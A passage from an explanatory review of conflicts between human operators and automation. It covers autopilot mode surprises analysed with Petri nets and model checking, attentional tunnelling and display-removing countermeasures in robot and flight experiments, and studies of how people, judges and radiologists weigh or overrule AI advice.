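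| What the aircraft did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Kept climbing after the autopilot disconnected | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first situation by slowing down in time, and another never flew fast enough to trigger the third. The pilots resolved the conflict in only 9 of the remaining 28 cases.

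The three situations went wrong in different ways. In the first, most pilots never noticed the change and said afterwards that they had been busy entering new instructions into the autopilot. (The researchers counted a second pilot as noticing because of his reaction at the time, but in the debriefing all eight who flew too high said they had been unaware of the change.) In the second, everyone noticed because they were watching the altimeter as the aircraft approached its target, but half took at least 18 seconds to make a relevant move, although they only had to press the autopilot button. In the third, most pilots saw that something was wrong but did not know why. Only one said he had understood it, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

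That last result gives some support to de Boer and Dekker's reading of their survey, since these pilots reported a failure when the autopilot was working as designed. It also suggests that training alone is a weak remedy. The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment, had studied the autopilot's logic until they could recite it, and had practised all three situations during an hour of training just before the test.

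The experiment has limits. Airline pilots have more experience of automation than the participants and might have done better. Everyone met the situations in the same order, and the workload differed between situations. The experiment also didn't test automatic transitions that the model classified as harmless, so the results don't show how well the model separates dangerous transitions from safe ones.

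The model also needed some human judgement to make its predictions. In the first situation, the display showed the new rate of climb in red, but Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots would miss it because the feedback was poor, so they treated the transition as unseen. This assumption about displays and attention was mostly right, but it could not be derived from the Petri net.

### Checking a design against what pilots expect

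Rushby had analysed the MD-88 case with *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a simplified system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a given rule. Rushby described both the autopilot and a pilot's *mental model* of it, the simplified set of rules by which a pilot might predict its behaviour. In this mental model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. The rule was that the autopilot and the mental model must always match on whether the aircraft is going to level off.

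The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke the rule: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. This is essentially what the captain did.

Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal description by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude, and warned that this repair might have side effects. When Rushby checked the repaired design, the program found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, capture would disarm but would remain armed in the mental model.

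Rushby changed that too, but the program found that this sensible repair had created another way to surprise the pilot. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The check succeeded only after Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage. Even the final model had only seven reachable states.

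Pizziol and colleagues object that this method requires assumptions about pilots' mental models. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, still describe extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a challenge. Rushby argues that he doesn't need one because he is looking for designs that invite errors, not proving that there are none. For that purpose, it is enough to check whether the automation violates expectations that a pilot could reasonably have.

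In their Petri nets, Pizziol and colleagues assume that the pilot understands the autopilot perfectly but may miss one of its changes. The pilot in Rushby's basic model misses nothing but follows simplified rules. The simulator results suggest that both kinds of pilot are worth modelling, because pilots mostly missed the change in the first situation but noticed and misunderstood it in the third.

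Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. The pilot's forgetting caused no surprises in the repaired design if a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. But the model treats looking and acting as a single step, so nothing can change between them. A real pilot needs time to look, and in the MD-88 case a tenth of a second was enough to change the effect of the captain's action.

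Trials with test pilots give more realistic behaviour but cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines model checking with simulation to find problems early in the design process.

### Searching with heuristics, and tracking during the flight

Vanderhaegen (2021), in *Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control*, searches for possible conflicts between drivers and two driving aids, one that keeps the car in its lane and one that controls its speed. His method describes each party by its competence, availability and possibility to act. For example, a driver who can steer well but is looking at a phone is competent but not available. The method then applies rules of thumb drawn from several kinds of reasoning, such as asking what would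 have happened if something had been different.

This approach can raise questions that a diagram of modes would leave out, but it doesn't explore every sequence as a model checker does. Vanderhaegen obtained feedback on the conflicts from 43 drivers and had another 17 people analyse them in a tutorial. Drivers' feedback can confirm that a conflict is plausible, but it can't show how often the conflict happens on the road or whether drivers would notice it.

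Dehais and colleagues proposed looking for conflicts during the flight instead. Their system would estimate the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading, track the crew's actions, and predict which combinations should come next. If the autopilot disconnected or changed mode by itself, the system would start a timer and compare its predictions with what happened.

Suppose an aircraft climbing to 21,000 feet briefly exceeds its maximum speed, and the autopilot disconnects. If the crew haven't switched it back on when the timer runs out, they may not have noticed the disconnection. If they switch it back on after the aircraft has passed 21,000 feet, the autopilot may enter vertical speed mode and keep climbing. That combination matches none of the predictions, so the system reports a conflict. But the pilots might be so absorbed in something else that they miss the warning, a state known as attentional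 tunnelling.

Such an assistant would need to check only the flight in progress, but would have to infer what the pilots know from what they do. Dehais and colleagues had not yet tested the proposal with pilots, and nine years later Pizziol and colleagues still described real-time detection as future work.

### What these methods miss

A model checker can find unexpected combinations of events, but only among the events included in its model. If a model of Ressac had allowed the helicopter to reach a waypoint under manual control, a search could have found the lost message before a flight in the rain exposed it. If the designers had assumed that only the autopilot would fly to waypoints, the search would have missed the problem. Pizziol and colleagues drew their net after the incident, when they knew what to include, and they don't claim that their method finds every conflict.

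Leaving physical limits out of a model is less dangerous than describing the automation wrongly. Rushby's model can approach the target altitude several times in a row, which a real aircraft could not do. These extra sequences may cause false alarms, but they cannot hide a problem from the kind of check he runs. However, Rushby says he has no idea whether the rules in his model match those of the real MD-88 autopilot.

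Rushby's method would probably be harder to apply to learned systems. It requires a manageable, finite set of states, which Rushby gets by modelling the changes between modes and ignoring what happens within each mode. That works for an autopilot because its designers defined the modes and the rules for changing them. A driving system that has learned to steer and brake from examples may have no defined modes except "on" and "off". Model checking could find cases where a driver wrongly thinks the system is on. But if the system suddenly brakes for a shadow, it stays on throughout, so the model contains no mode change for the driver to miss.

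Designers could try to describe such behaviour by its probability, but Wang and Pinto found that the formal models of operators they surveyed generally offered little support for uncertainty.

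## What does a conflict do to the operator's attention?

A warning about a conflict helps only if the operator notices it. In attentional tunnelling, the operator fixates on one display or task and can miss even alarms. This often comes with *perseveration*, which is continuing an activity after it has stopped making sense. For example, a pilot might keep reprogramming an autopilot that has behaved oddly, although an alarm is sounding and flying by hand would solve the problem.

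Tessier and Dehais suggest that conflict and tunnelling can form a vicious circle:

1. The automation does something the operator did not expect, and the two come into conflict.
2. The operator concentrates on the conflict, or on finishing the task that it interrupted.
3. The operator therefore misses the alarms and displays that would explain what the automation is doing.
4. With a wrong picture of the situation, the operator does not expect the automation's next action either, and the conflict continues.

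They also cite a report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, that attributes more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft accidents to attentional tunnelling. That figure covers tunnelling from any cause, though, and many light aircraft have little automation that could conflict with the pilot.

### The robot that went home

The experiment with the ground robot whose battery was failing provides more direct evidence. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account. The participants were 13 French defence staff who had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room, watched the robot's surroundings on a panoramic video display, and wore an eye tracker and electrodes that recorded heart rate.

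The robot drove to a search area by itself and looked for a target. A message then asked the operator to take over with a joystick and compare two short messages written on opposite sides of the target, which meant bringing the camera to within 1.5 metres. While the operator was doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began returning to base. Three things changed on the screen:

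- The battery icon turned orange, with the words "Low battery" below it.
- The control mode changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice.
- The current stage of the mission changed to "Back to base".

The operator could still override the robot with the joystick, but it rolled away again as soon as the operator let go. The participants knew that they should let the robot return immediately when its battery was low, because they had been told to and had practised the situation once during 20 minutes of training.

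Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to identify the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen in the 50 seconds they had. The other four noticed the failure and let the robot go.

| After the battery failure | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
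| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |

The last row supports what the participants said. The other rows are harder to interpret, because the four who let go of the joystick had nothing left to steer, so they had less reason to watch the video or feel tense. A more informative comparison is between the nine and themselves a moment earlier, when they were already steering by video but the robot was not yet resisting. After the battery failed, their heart rates rose further, they spent even more time on the video, and their gaze moved between areas less often. Dehais and colleagues attribute this to stress from the conflict, since the visual demands of steering had not increased.

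But the narrowing had begun before the conflict. The nine had spent more of their time on the video with each stage of the mission. The four who later noticed the failure had looked at more of the screen from the start, and their heart rates had been lower during the search and the steering. The experiment had no group that steered for equally long without a conflict, so it can't show how much of the tunnelling the conflict caused. The circle may well start at its second step, when an operator absorbed in a demanding task misses signs that would have let them prevent the conflict. Similarly, in the autopilot experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, most pilots missed an unexpected climb because they were busy entering instructions.

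### Looking without noticing

An earlier account by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, gives results for each of 14 participants. Ten did not understand the conflict, though seven of them had looked at one or more of the three signs, and one had even looked at the battery icon. The two accounts agree if this person is the one missing from the later count of 13. The four who understood had all looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign, and their conflicts with the robot lasted 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds.

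Operators can evidently look at a sign without taking it in, particularly if it is a single word such as "Supervised". An eye tracker can therefore show that an operator missed a sign, but not that the operator understood it.

### Taking the display away

Another alarm is unlikely to help an operator who is already missing alarms. The psychologists Posner and Dehaene describe a shift of attention as three steps: disengaging from one thing, moving, and engaging with another. An alarm gives the operator something new to engage with but may not help them disengage from what already holds their attention.

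*Cognitive countermeasures* are meant to help with that step. They briefly remove the information the operator is fixated on and show a short message in its place. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron developed the idea for pilots in *GHOST*, as the last part of a system that would reconstruct a pilot's actions and detect conflicts in them.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested a countermeasure with the ground robot. When the battery failed, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced it for three seconds, and stayed on top of the video for three more seconds after it returned. The robot stood still throughout.

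All 11 participants who received the countermeasure noticed the failure and understood why the robot was leaving. According to Tessier and Dehais, nine of them returned control at once, and the other two continued because they thought the battery would last long enough. The 2011 paper reports that ten let the robot return and only one persisted. The difference probably comes from one participant who gave up control after 26 seconds, according to Mercier and colleagues' table.

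For the two who continued, the message turned a knowledge conflict into a logical one, because they now knew about the battery but still put the target first. Similarly, in an earlier flight simulator study, 2 of the 13 pilots who received a countermeasure continued to land although they knew it was dangerous.

### How strong is the comparison?

Of the 12 participants who did not receive the countermeasure, 4 let the robot return, compared with 10 of the 11 who did receive it. If the countermeasure had no effect, randomly dividing the same people would produce a gap at least this large about once in 100 times, by Fisher's exact test. If only nine of the 11 are counted as having let the robot return, the figure is about 4 in 100. Chance is therefore not a very likely explanation, even with such small groups.

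It is less clear how the groups were formed. The 2011 paper reports random assignment, but Mercier and colleagues describe the countermeasure trial as a second experiment that repeated the first. If the groups took part at different times, other differences between them could have affected the results.

The three papers' results without a countermeasure also very probably come from one group of people with different exclusions, so they don't independently confirm each other. The papers report failure by 10 of 14, 9 of 13 and 8 of 12 people, which leaves four who understood each time. The averages are also consistent with a single group. In the 2012 paper, the nine who failed looked at about 28 screen areas in total and the four who understood looked at 31, for a total of 59. Leaving out one person who looked at three areas would give an average of 56 ÷ 12 = 4.67, and the 2011 paper reports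 4.66.

The countermeasure also combined a blank display, a message and a robot that stopped moving. No participant was shown the message while the video stayed on, so the message alone might have been enough. There is some evidence that removing the video helped. During the blank second, before any message appeared, 9 of the 11 participants looked away from the video area, and 8 of those 9 looked at the battery gauge or the mission stage.

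The message appeared at the moment of the failure, before people had begun to struggle with the robot, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a countermeasure works on an operator who has already been struggling for half a minute. The robot was also right every time. If a faulty sensor had sent it home with a full battery, the same message would presumably have led most operators to abandon the target needlessly. A countermeasure that works this well could also increase overreliance.

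### Detecting tunnelling as it happens

In the experiment, the experimenter decided when the battery would fail, so the software did not need to detect tunnelling. In ordinary use, a system would have to detect it before intervening.

Tessier and Dehais describe a way to estimate an operator's attentional tunnelling from five measures. Three come from an eye tracker: the share of time spent on the video and, within a set period, the number of screen areas the operator looks at and the number of times their gaze moves between areas. The other two are the heart rate and how much it varies. One set of rules turns the gaze measures into a score for focus, another turns the heart measures into a score for cardiac stress, and a third combines the two scores into a level of tunnelling.

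The rules are *fuzzy*, which means they have no sharp limits. An ordinary rule might treat 91% of the time on the video as excessive and 89% as normal. In a fuzzy rule, a value can count as high to some degree between 0 and 1. For example, if an operator's focus is high to degree 0.8 and cardiac stress to degree 0.6 (invented numbers), a rule that requires both might give tunnelling a degree of 0.6, the smaller of the two.

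Tessier and Dehais present results for two participants. For both, the alert level rose to high during manual steering. It stayed high for the participant who never understood the conflict. For the one who did, it fell over about ten seconds, but only after the conflict had ended.

Tessier and Dehais say that both results match the observed behaviour. But the alert level was high for both people when the battery failed, which is when a countermeasure would have been most useful. One of them then resolved the conflict without help. The rules may have been detecting the concentration that steering a robot by video requires even without a conflict. Two examples are also far too few to estimate how often the method would be wrong.

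Heart rate is probably a less useful signal than eye tracking. Dehais and colleagues note that heart rate also responds to emotion, varies considerably between people and is slow to reveal a change. Eye tracking also shows where the operator is fixated, and a system needs this information to remove the right display. Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) concentrated on eye movements in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*.

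A trained classifier can replace the handwritten rules. In *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019), 13 people worked on simulated piloting tasks while an eye tracker recorded the direction of their gaze. The researchers used *detrended fluctuation analysis*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Add up the signal's deviations from its average, to get a running total.
2. Cut this total into windows of length *n*, and subtract the straight-line trend within each.
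3. Measure the typical size of the remaining fluctuations, *F*(*n*), and repeat for other window lengths.

If *F*(*n*) grows roughly in proportion to *n* to the power *α*, then *α* describes how fluctuations over short and long periods are related. The researchers trained a classifier on such properties of the gaze recordings, and their preliminary results were promising. The method doesn't require dividing the screen into areas first. However, the scenarios were designed to produce different levels of mental workload, which might lead to tunnelling. A classifier trained on them might therefore detect heavy workload rather than tunnelling.

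Tunnelling that matters is presumably rare, so false alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose an operator tunnels in 10 of every 1,000 minutes, and a detector detects 90% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It will intervene correctly 9 times and wrongly 99 times.

### Can a countermeasure hide something the operator needs?

Each of those 99 false alarms would take a display away from an operator who was using it properly. Even a correct intervention can be dangerous, because the operator may need the display they are fixated on to steer. In the robot experiment, stopping the robot removed this danger, but an aircraft can't stop in the air.

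Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that removing information, even briefly, could endanger safety. They would use countermeasures only after ordinary alerts have failed, and only in very hazardous situations, such as a threat of collision or a wrong landing gear setting. This would reduce unnecessary interventions, but it would concentrate interventions in situations where a few seconds matter most. A pilot facing a collision may be fixated on the display that shows how to avoid it.

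The objection is weaker when the same information is available elsewhere. Dehais and colleagues therefore consider head-up displays, which show flight information in the pilot's forward view, particularly suitable for countermeasures. A pilot who briefly loses that image can still read the instruments below it.

Tessier and Dehais also mention "subliminal" guidance as a way to influence operators without disturbing them. That might avoid the blank screen, but operators can't question guidance they don't know they are receiving. Because the message was explicit, the two participants who kept control of the robot could weigh it against their own estimate of the battery.

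Countermeasures could also involve sound. Dehais and colleagues suggest silencing low-priority alerts until the operator has dealt with the most urgent problem, since several alarms at once can be confusing. This carries a similar risk, because in the overspeed incident described earlier, the lower-priority alarm signalled the autopilot's disconnection.

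## What do people do when advice contradicts their own judgement?

An operator who notices a conflict with an aid still has to decide whether to trust the aid or their own judgement. Researchers know most about this decision from desk work such as medical diagnosis, where they can count how often the person and the aid were each right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Some were doctors, who looked for skin cancer in photographs or classified growths in colonoscopy videos. The others, mostly laypeople, judged whether videos were deepfakes, whether headlines were true, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether beer and book reviews were positive, or whether an offender would be arrested again.

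Berger and his co-authors compare two procedures. In the first, the AI advises and the person makes the final decision. In the second, which they call a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers calculated the results of the second procedure without running it. They paired everyone who had judged the same case and used the answers those people had already given without advice. A real tiebreaker might know that the case was disputed, which could change their judgement.

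### Passing over good advice

The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of all cases, it was right and contradicted the person, who adopted its answer only 34% of the time. People therefore rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases. In another 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and contradicted a person who was right.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right after seeing the advice | Right after a tiebreak |
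|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI twice as often as people who received advice, but they also sided with a wrong AI more than half the time. They still made fewer errors overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. Disputed cases that ended in a wrong answer made up about 16.5% of all cases after advice, compared with 13% after a tiebreak. The paper's direct estimate of the gap is slightly larger, at 4.45 percentage points.

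Someone who always sided with the AI would also be wrong about 13% of disputed cases, so on these averages the tiebreaker did no better than the AI alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments, which similarly found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is. If their errors are independent, the confirmation tree gives the right answer with probability

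*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term the AI is wrong and both people are right, and in the third the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. For the hotel reviews, *h* was 0.51 and *a* was 0.87, so the formula gives about 0.69. A tiebreaker who is hardly better than a coin throws away much of what a good AI contributes. With the headlines it would have been unwise to rely on the AI, an older version of ChatGPT, because it classified only 52% of them correctly. (The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong.)

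Real errors are not independent either. The figures above imply that people working alone were right in about 69% of cases, but as tiebreakers they were right in only 47% of the cases where the AI had wrongly contradicted someone. A second person is therefore a weaker check on the AI than their overall accuracy suggests, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

The tree had the higher average in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, but in four of them the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

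### Why do people keep their own answer?

People might be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they might be reluctant to accept any advice. Berger and colleagues separate these explanations with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It needs two rates: how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them, and how often they accept incorrect advice that contradicts them. Here those are 34% and 20%. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.34) is −0.41 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84. The ability to discriminate, *d*′, is the difference between the two positions, and the bias, *c*, is their average with the sign reversed:

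*d*′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43

*c* = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) ≈ 0.63

A *d*′ of zero would mean that people accept good and bad advice equally often. Someone who accepted 84% of correct advice and 16% of incorrect advice would have a *d*′ of about 2, so 0.43 is low. A positive *c* indicates reluctance to accept advice. On average, then, people were poor at telling good advice from bad and were reluctant to accept advice. The researchers calculated *d*′ and *c* separately for each dataset, and with these values the model correctly predicted the better procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons.

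Low discrimination is the harder problem to solve. If people become more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it, they will also accept more bad advice. Accepting more advice is still worthwhile if the AI is much better at the task than they are, as with the hotel reviews.

Someone who has already given an answer may also want to defend it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern appeared in every dataset, including some in which people saw the advice before answering. But the evidence from those datasets is less direct, because different people answered with and without advice, and the researchers had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups.

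Being contradicted also causes *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when they hold beliefs that don't fit together, such as "I judged this carefully" and "a usually reliable system says I'm wrong". People can relieve it by changing their answer or by thinking less of the system. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 432 employees. The experiment compared high with low conflict between the employee and the AI, cooperative with competitive goals, and critical with non-critical decisions.

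Greater conflict between the advice and people's own judgement caused more dissonance. People with more dissonance were more averse to AI and had lower epistemic motivation (roughly, the wish to understand a question properly) and lower social motivation (roughly, the wish to reach a good result together). If this is right, people put less effort into examining advice when it contradicts them, which is when they most need to do so.

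Conflict produced more dissonance when the decision was critical. It also produced more when employees saw the AI as a competitor, but only in critical decisions. A company that introduces an aid as a possible replacement for its staff may therefore meet the most resistance where errors are most serious. Experimenters can assign people to high or low conflict but not to a level of dissonance, so the link from conflict to dissonance is more certain than the later steps in the chain. Aversion to an AI isn't always a mistake, since employees are better off avoiding one that gives poor advice.

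### When several advisers disagree

An operator who can't judge advice directly might check whether other advisers agree with it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They answered, saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the test cases.

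Panels of three AI advisers improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but panels of five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to rely on the advice.

Trusting a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree they are right 93% of the time. Three copies of the same model always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were somewhere in between, because they were different decision trees trained on the same 500 cases. A person who sees only three matching answers cannot tell how independent they are. The same is true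 for anyone who asks three chatbots that learned from much the same text.

Mishra and colleagues studied disagreement within a single AI system. Their 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

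Participants followed the AI's advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, including when the advice was wrong. When they could see that the assessments disagreed, they behaved no differently from participants who saw only the combined advice.

In this experiment, ignoring the disagreement did no harm because disagreement was not a sign of error, though it probably is in many real systems. The experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to use an informative warning, particularly if someone explained it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

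Dissent did make a difference in the panel experiment, possibly because a dissenting adviser gives the person a complete alternative answer, while the car-pricing system still gave one overall verdict.

### Who is right when judges overrule an algorithm?

In the United States, many judges receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The estimate comes with a recommendation, which judges often overrule. They may overrule it because they have information the algorithm doesn't use, or because they are tired, prejudiced or swayed by a misleading detail.

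In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges improved or worsened outcomes when they overruled an algorithm. A judge might overrule it because she wants to release fewer people, which is a preference and not an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would miss court or be arrested, the judge's choices made the outcome worse.

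Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, which is a problem because the algorithm might have released some of them. But the city in the study assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate these outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

By overruling an algorithm, judges raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, but that is only about six people, as there were 62 judges according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

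Successful and unsuccessful judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used. They differed in how they used *private information*, which the judge had but the algorithm didn't use. Unsuccessful judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to aggravating factors in the pretrial report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, unsuccessful judges attached more importance to race, while successful judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

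Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the data available to both judge and algorithm. Like the lens model described earlier, it keeps a judge's usual way of weighing the evidence and leaves out everything else. Successful judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they used was valuable, but unsuccessful judges did worse than theirs, so the additional information only added noise to their decisions.

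The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to let only the successful judges overrule the algorithm would therefore have to identify them by their results, which takes many cases and a good estimate of the missing outcomes.

The algorithm isn't always the right standard either. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents early data from the first randomised trial of another pretrial risk score, and suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who releases more people than the score recommends might be correcting an error. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that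 judges often override algorithms to detain people recommended for release.

The same review describes a more encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors. This fits an argument in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) that people should be able to override an algorithm when its data are wrong or the case is unusual. In those situations, a person likely has relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

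A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible explanation is that judges find a release easier to defend if the algorithm supported it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so greater scrutiny led judges to follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

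### Who is right when radiologists disagree with AI?

The comparison is more direct in radiology, where a later examination or an expert panel can often establish what an image showed, but the results still vary greatly.

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary et al., 2026) describes a hospital where radiologists could choose to consult an AI about possible fractures. The AI's answer differed from the radiologist's report in 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and missed 37 that they found. Overall, the AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067, so the AI must have been right in 76 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 68.

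*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, groups its results by the radiologists' experience. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counts the cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI about children with brittle bones. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compares an AI's output with the original reports on 650 scans.

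| Task | Disagreements | Radiologists right |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures, AI optional | 144 | 47% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 45% |
| Mammograms, senior residents | 380 | 37% |
| Mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 33% |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | 86 | 88% |
| Lung nodules | 546 | Over 99% |

The last two rows overstate how often radiologists are right when they disagree with the AI. Five people who agree with each other are more reliable than one, and brittle bones may be unlike most of the bones the AI learned from. For the lung nodules, another radiologist reviewed the disputed cases to decide who was right, and may have been inclined to agree with a colleague. Many of those disagreements also concerned details such as the size of a nodule that needed no treatment.

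In the mammogram rows, experience clearly helps, but even consultants were right in just under half of their disagreements with the AI. None of these figures measures how often a radiologist saw the AI's answer, considered it and rejected it. Some radiologists in the first hospital, for example, may never have opened it.

British researchers have studied deliberate overrides on a larger scale. In the British breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and others arbitrate if the two disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from about 45,600 women, replaced the second reader with an AI, and had pairs of readers arbitrate as usual.

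Arbitrators cleared about 3,900 healthy women whom the first reader or the AI would have recalled for further tests. They also cleared about 117 women with cancer, including 93 whom the AI had correctly flagged. Of those 93 cancers, 28 came to light through symptoms between screenings and 52 at the next screening, about three years later. The arbitrators therefore rejected most of the early detections that the AI might have added. Screening with the AI found about as many cancers as screening with two people.

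Some of those overrides were reasonable. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had not marked it correctly. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot and overruled the AI judged the evidence soundly, even though the woman did have cancer.

Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms to compare in 75% of the 93 cases, versus about 50% of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. They said the older images influenced their decision in about two thirds of the cases that had them. As with the judges, having more information doesn't guarantee a better override.

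### What do the remedies cost?

One simple remedy is to have people judge first and to show them the AI's opinion only if it differs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this used in German screening centres. The AI alerted radiologists when they had found nothing suspicious in images that it rated highly suspicious. It issued 2,233 alerts among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers.

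The alerts added little reading time overall because they appeared in fewer than one examination in a hundred. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not lead to more recalls. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the researchers adjusted for differences between them.

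The radiologists' first judgement was not entirely independent, because the AI also labelled some examinations "normal" in their worklist. Radiologists and their colleagues still examined 8,032 of these more closely and found 20 cancers, about one for every 400 examinations. Accepted alerts led to about one cancer for every five. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected are harder to judge, because there is usually no outcome to check until a cancer causes symptoms or appears at the next screening.

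A tiebreaker costs more because it requires a second person, who would have been needed in 20–49% of cases in Berger and colleagues' datasets. In five studies that allowed the comparison, a tiebreaker from the most accurate third of participants made the tree 6 to 17 points more accurate than ordinary advice, depending on the first person's skill, while one from the least accurate third made it 1 to 3 points less accurate. An organisation could therefore reserve its best people for disputed cases. Separate first judgements would also keep everyone in practice, which could help prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

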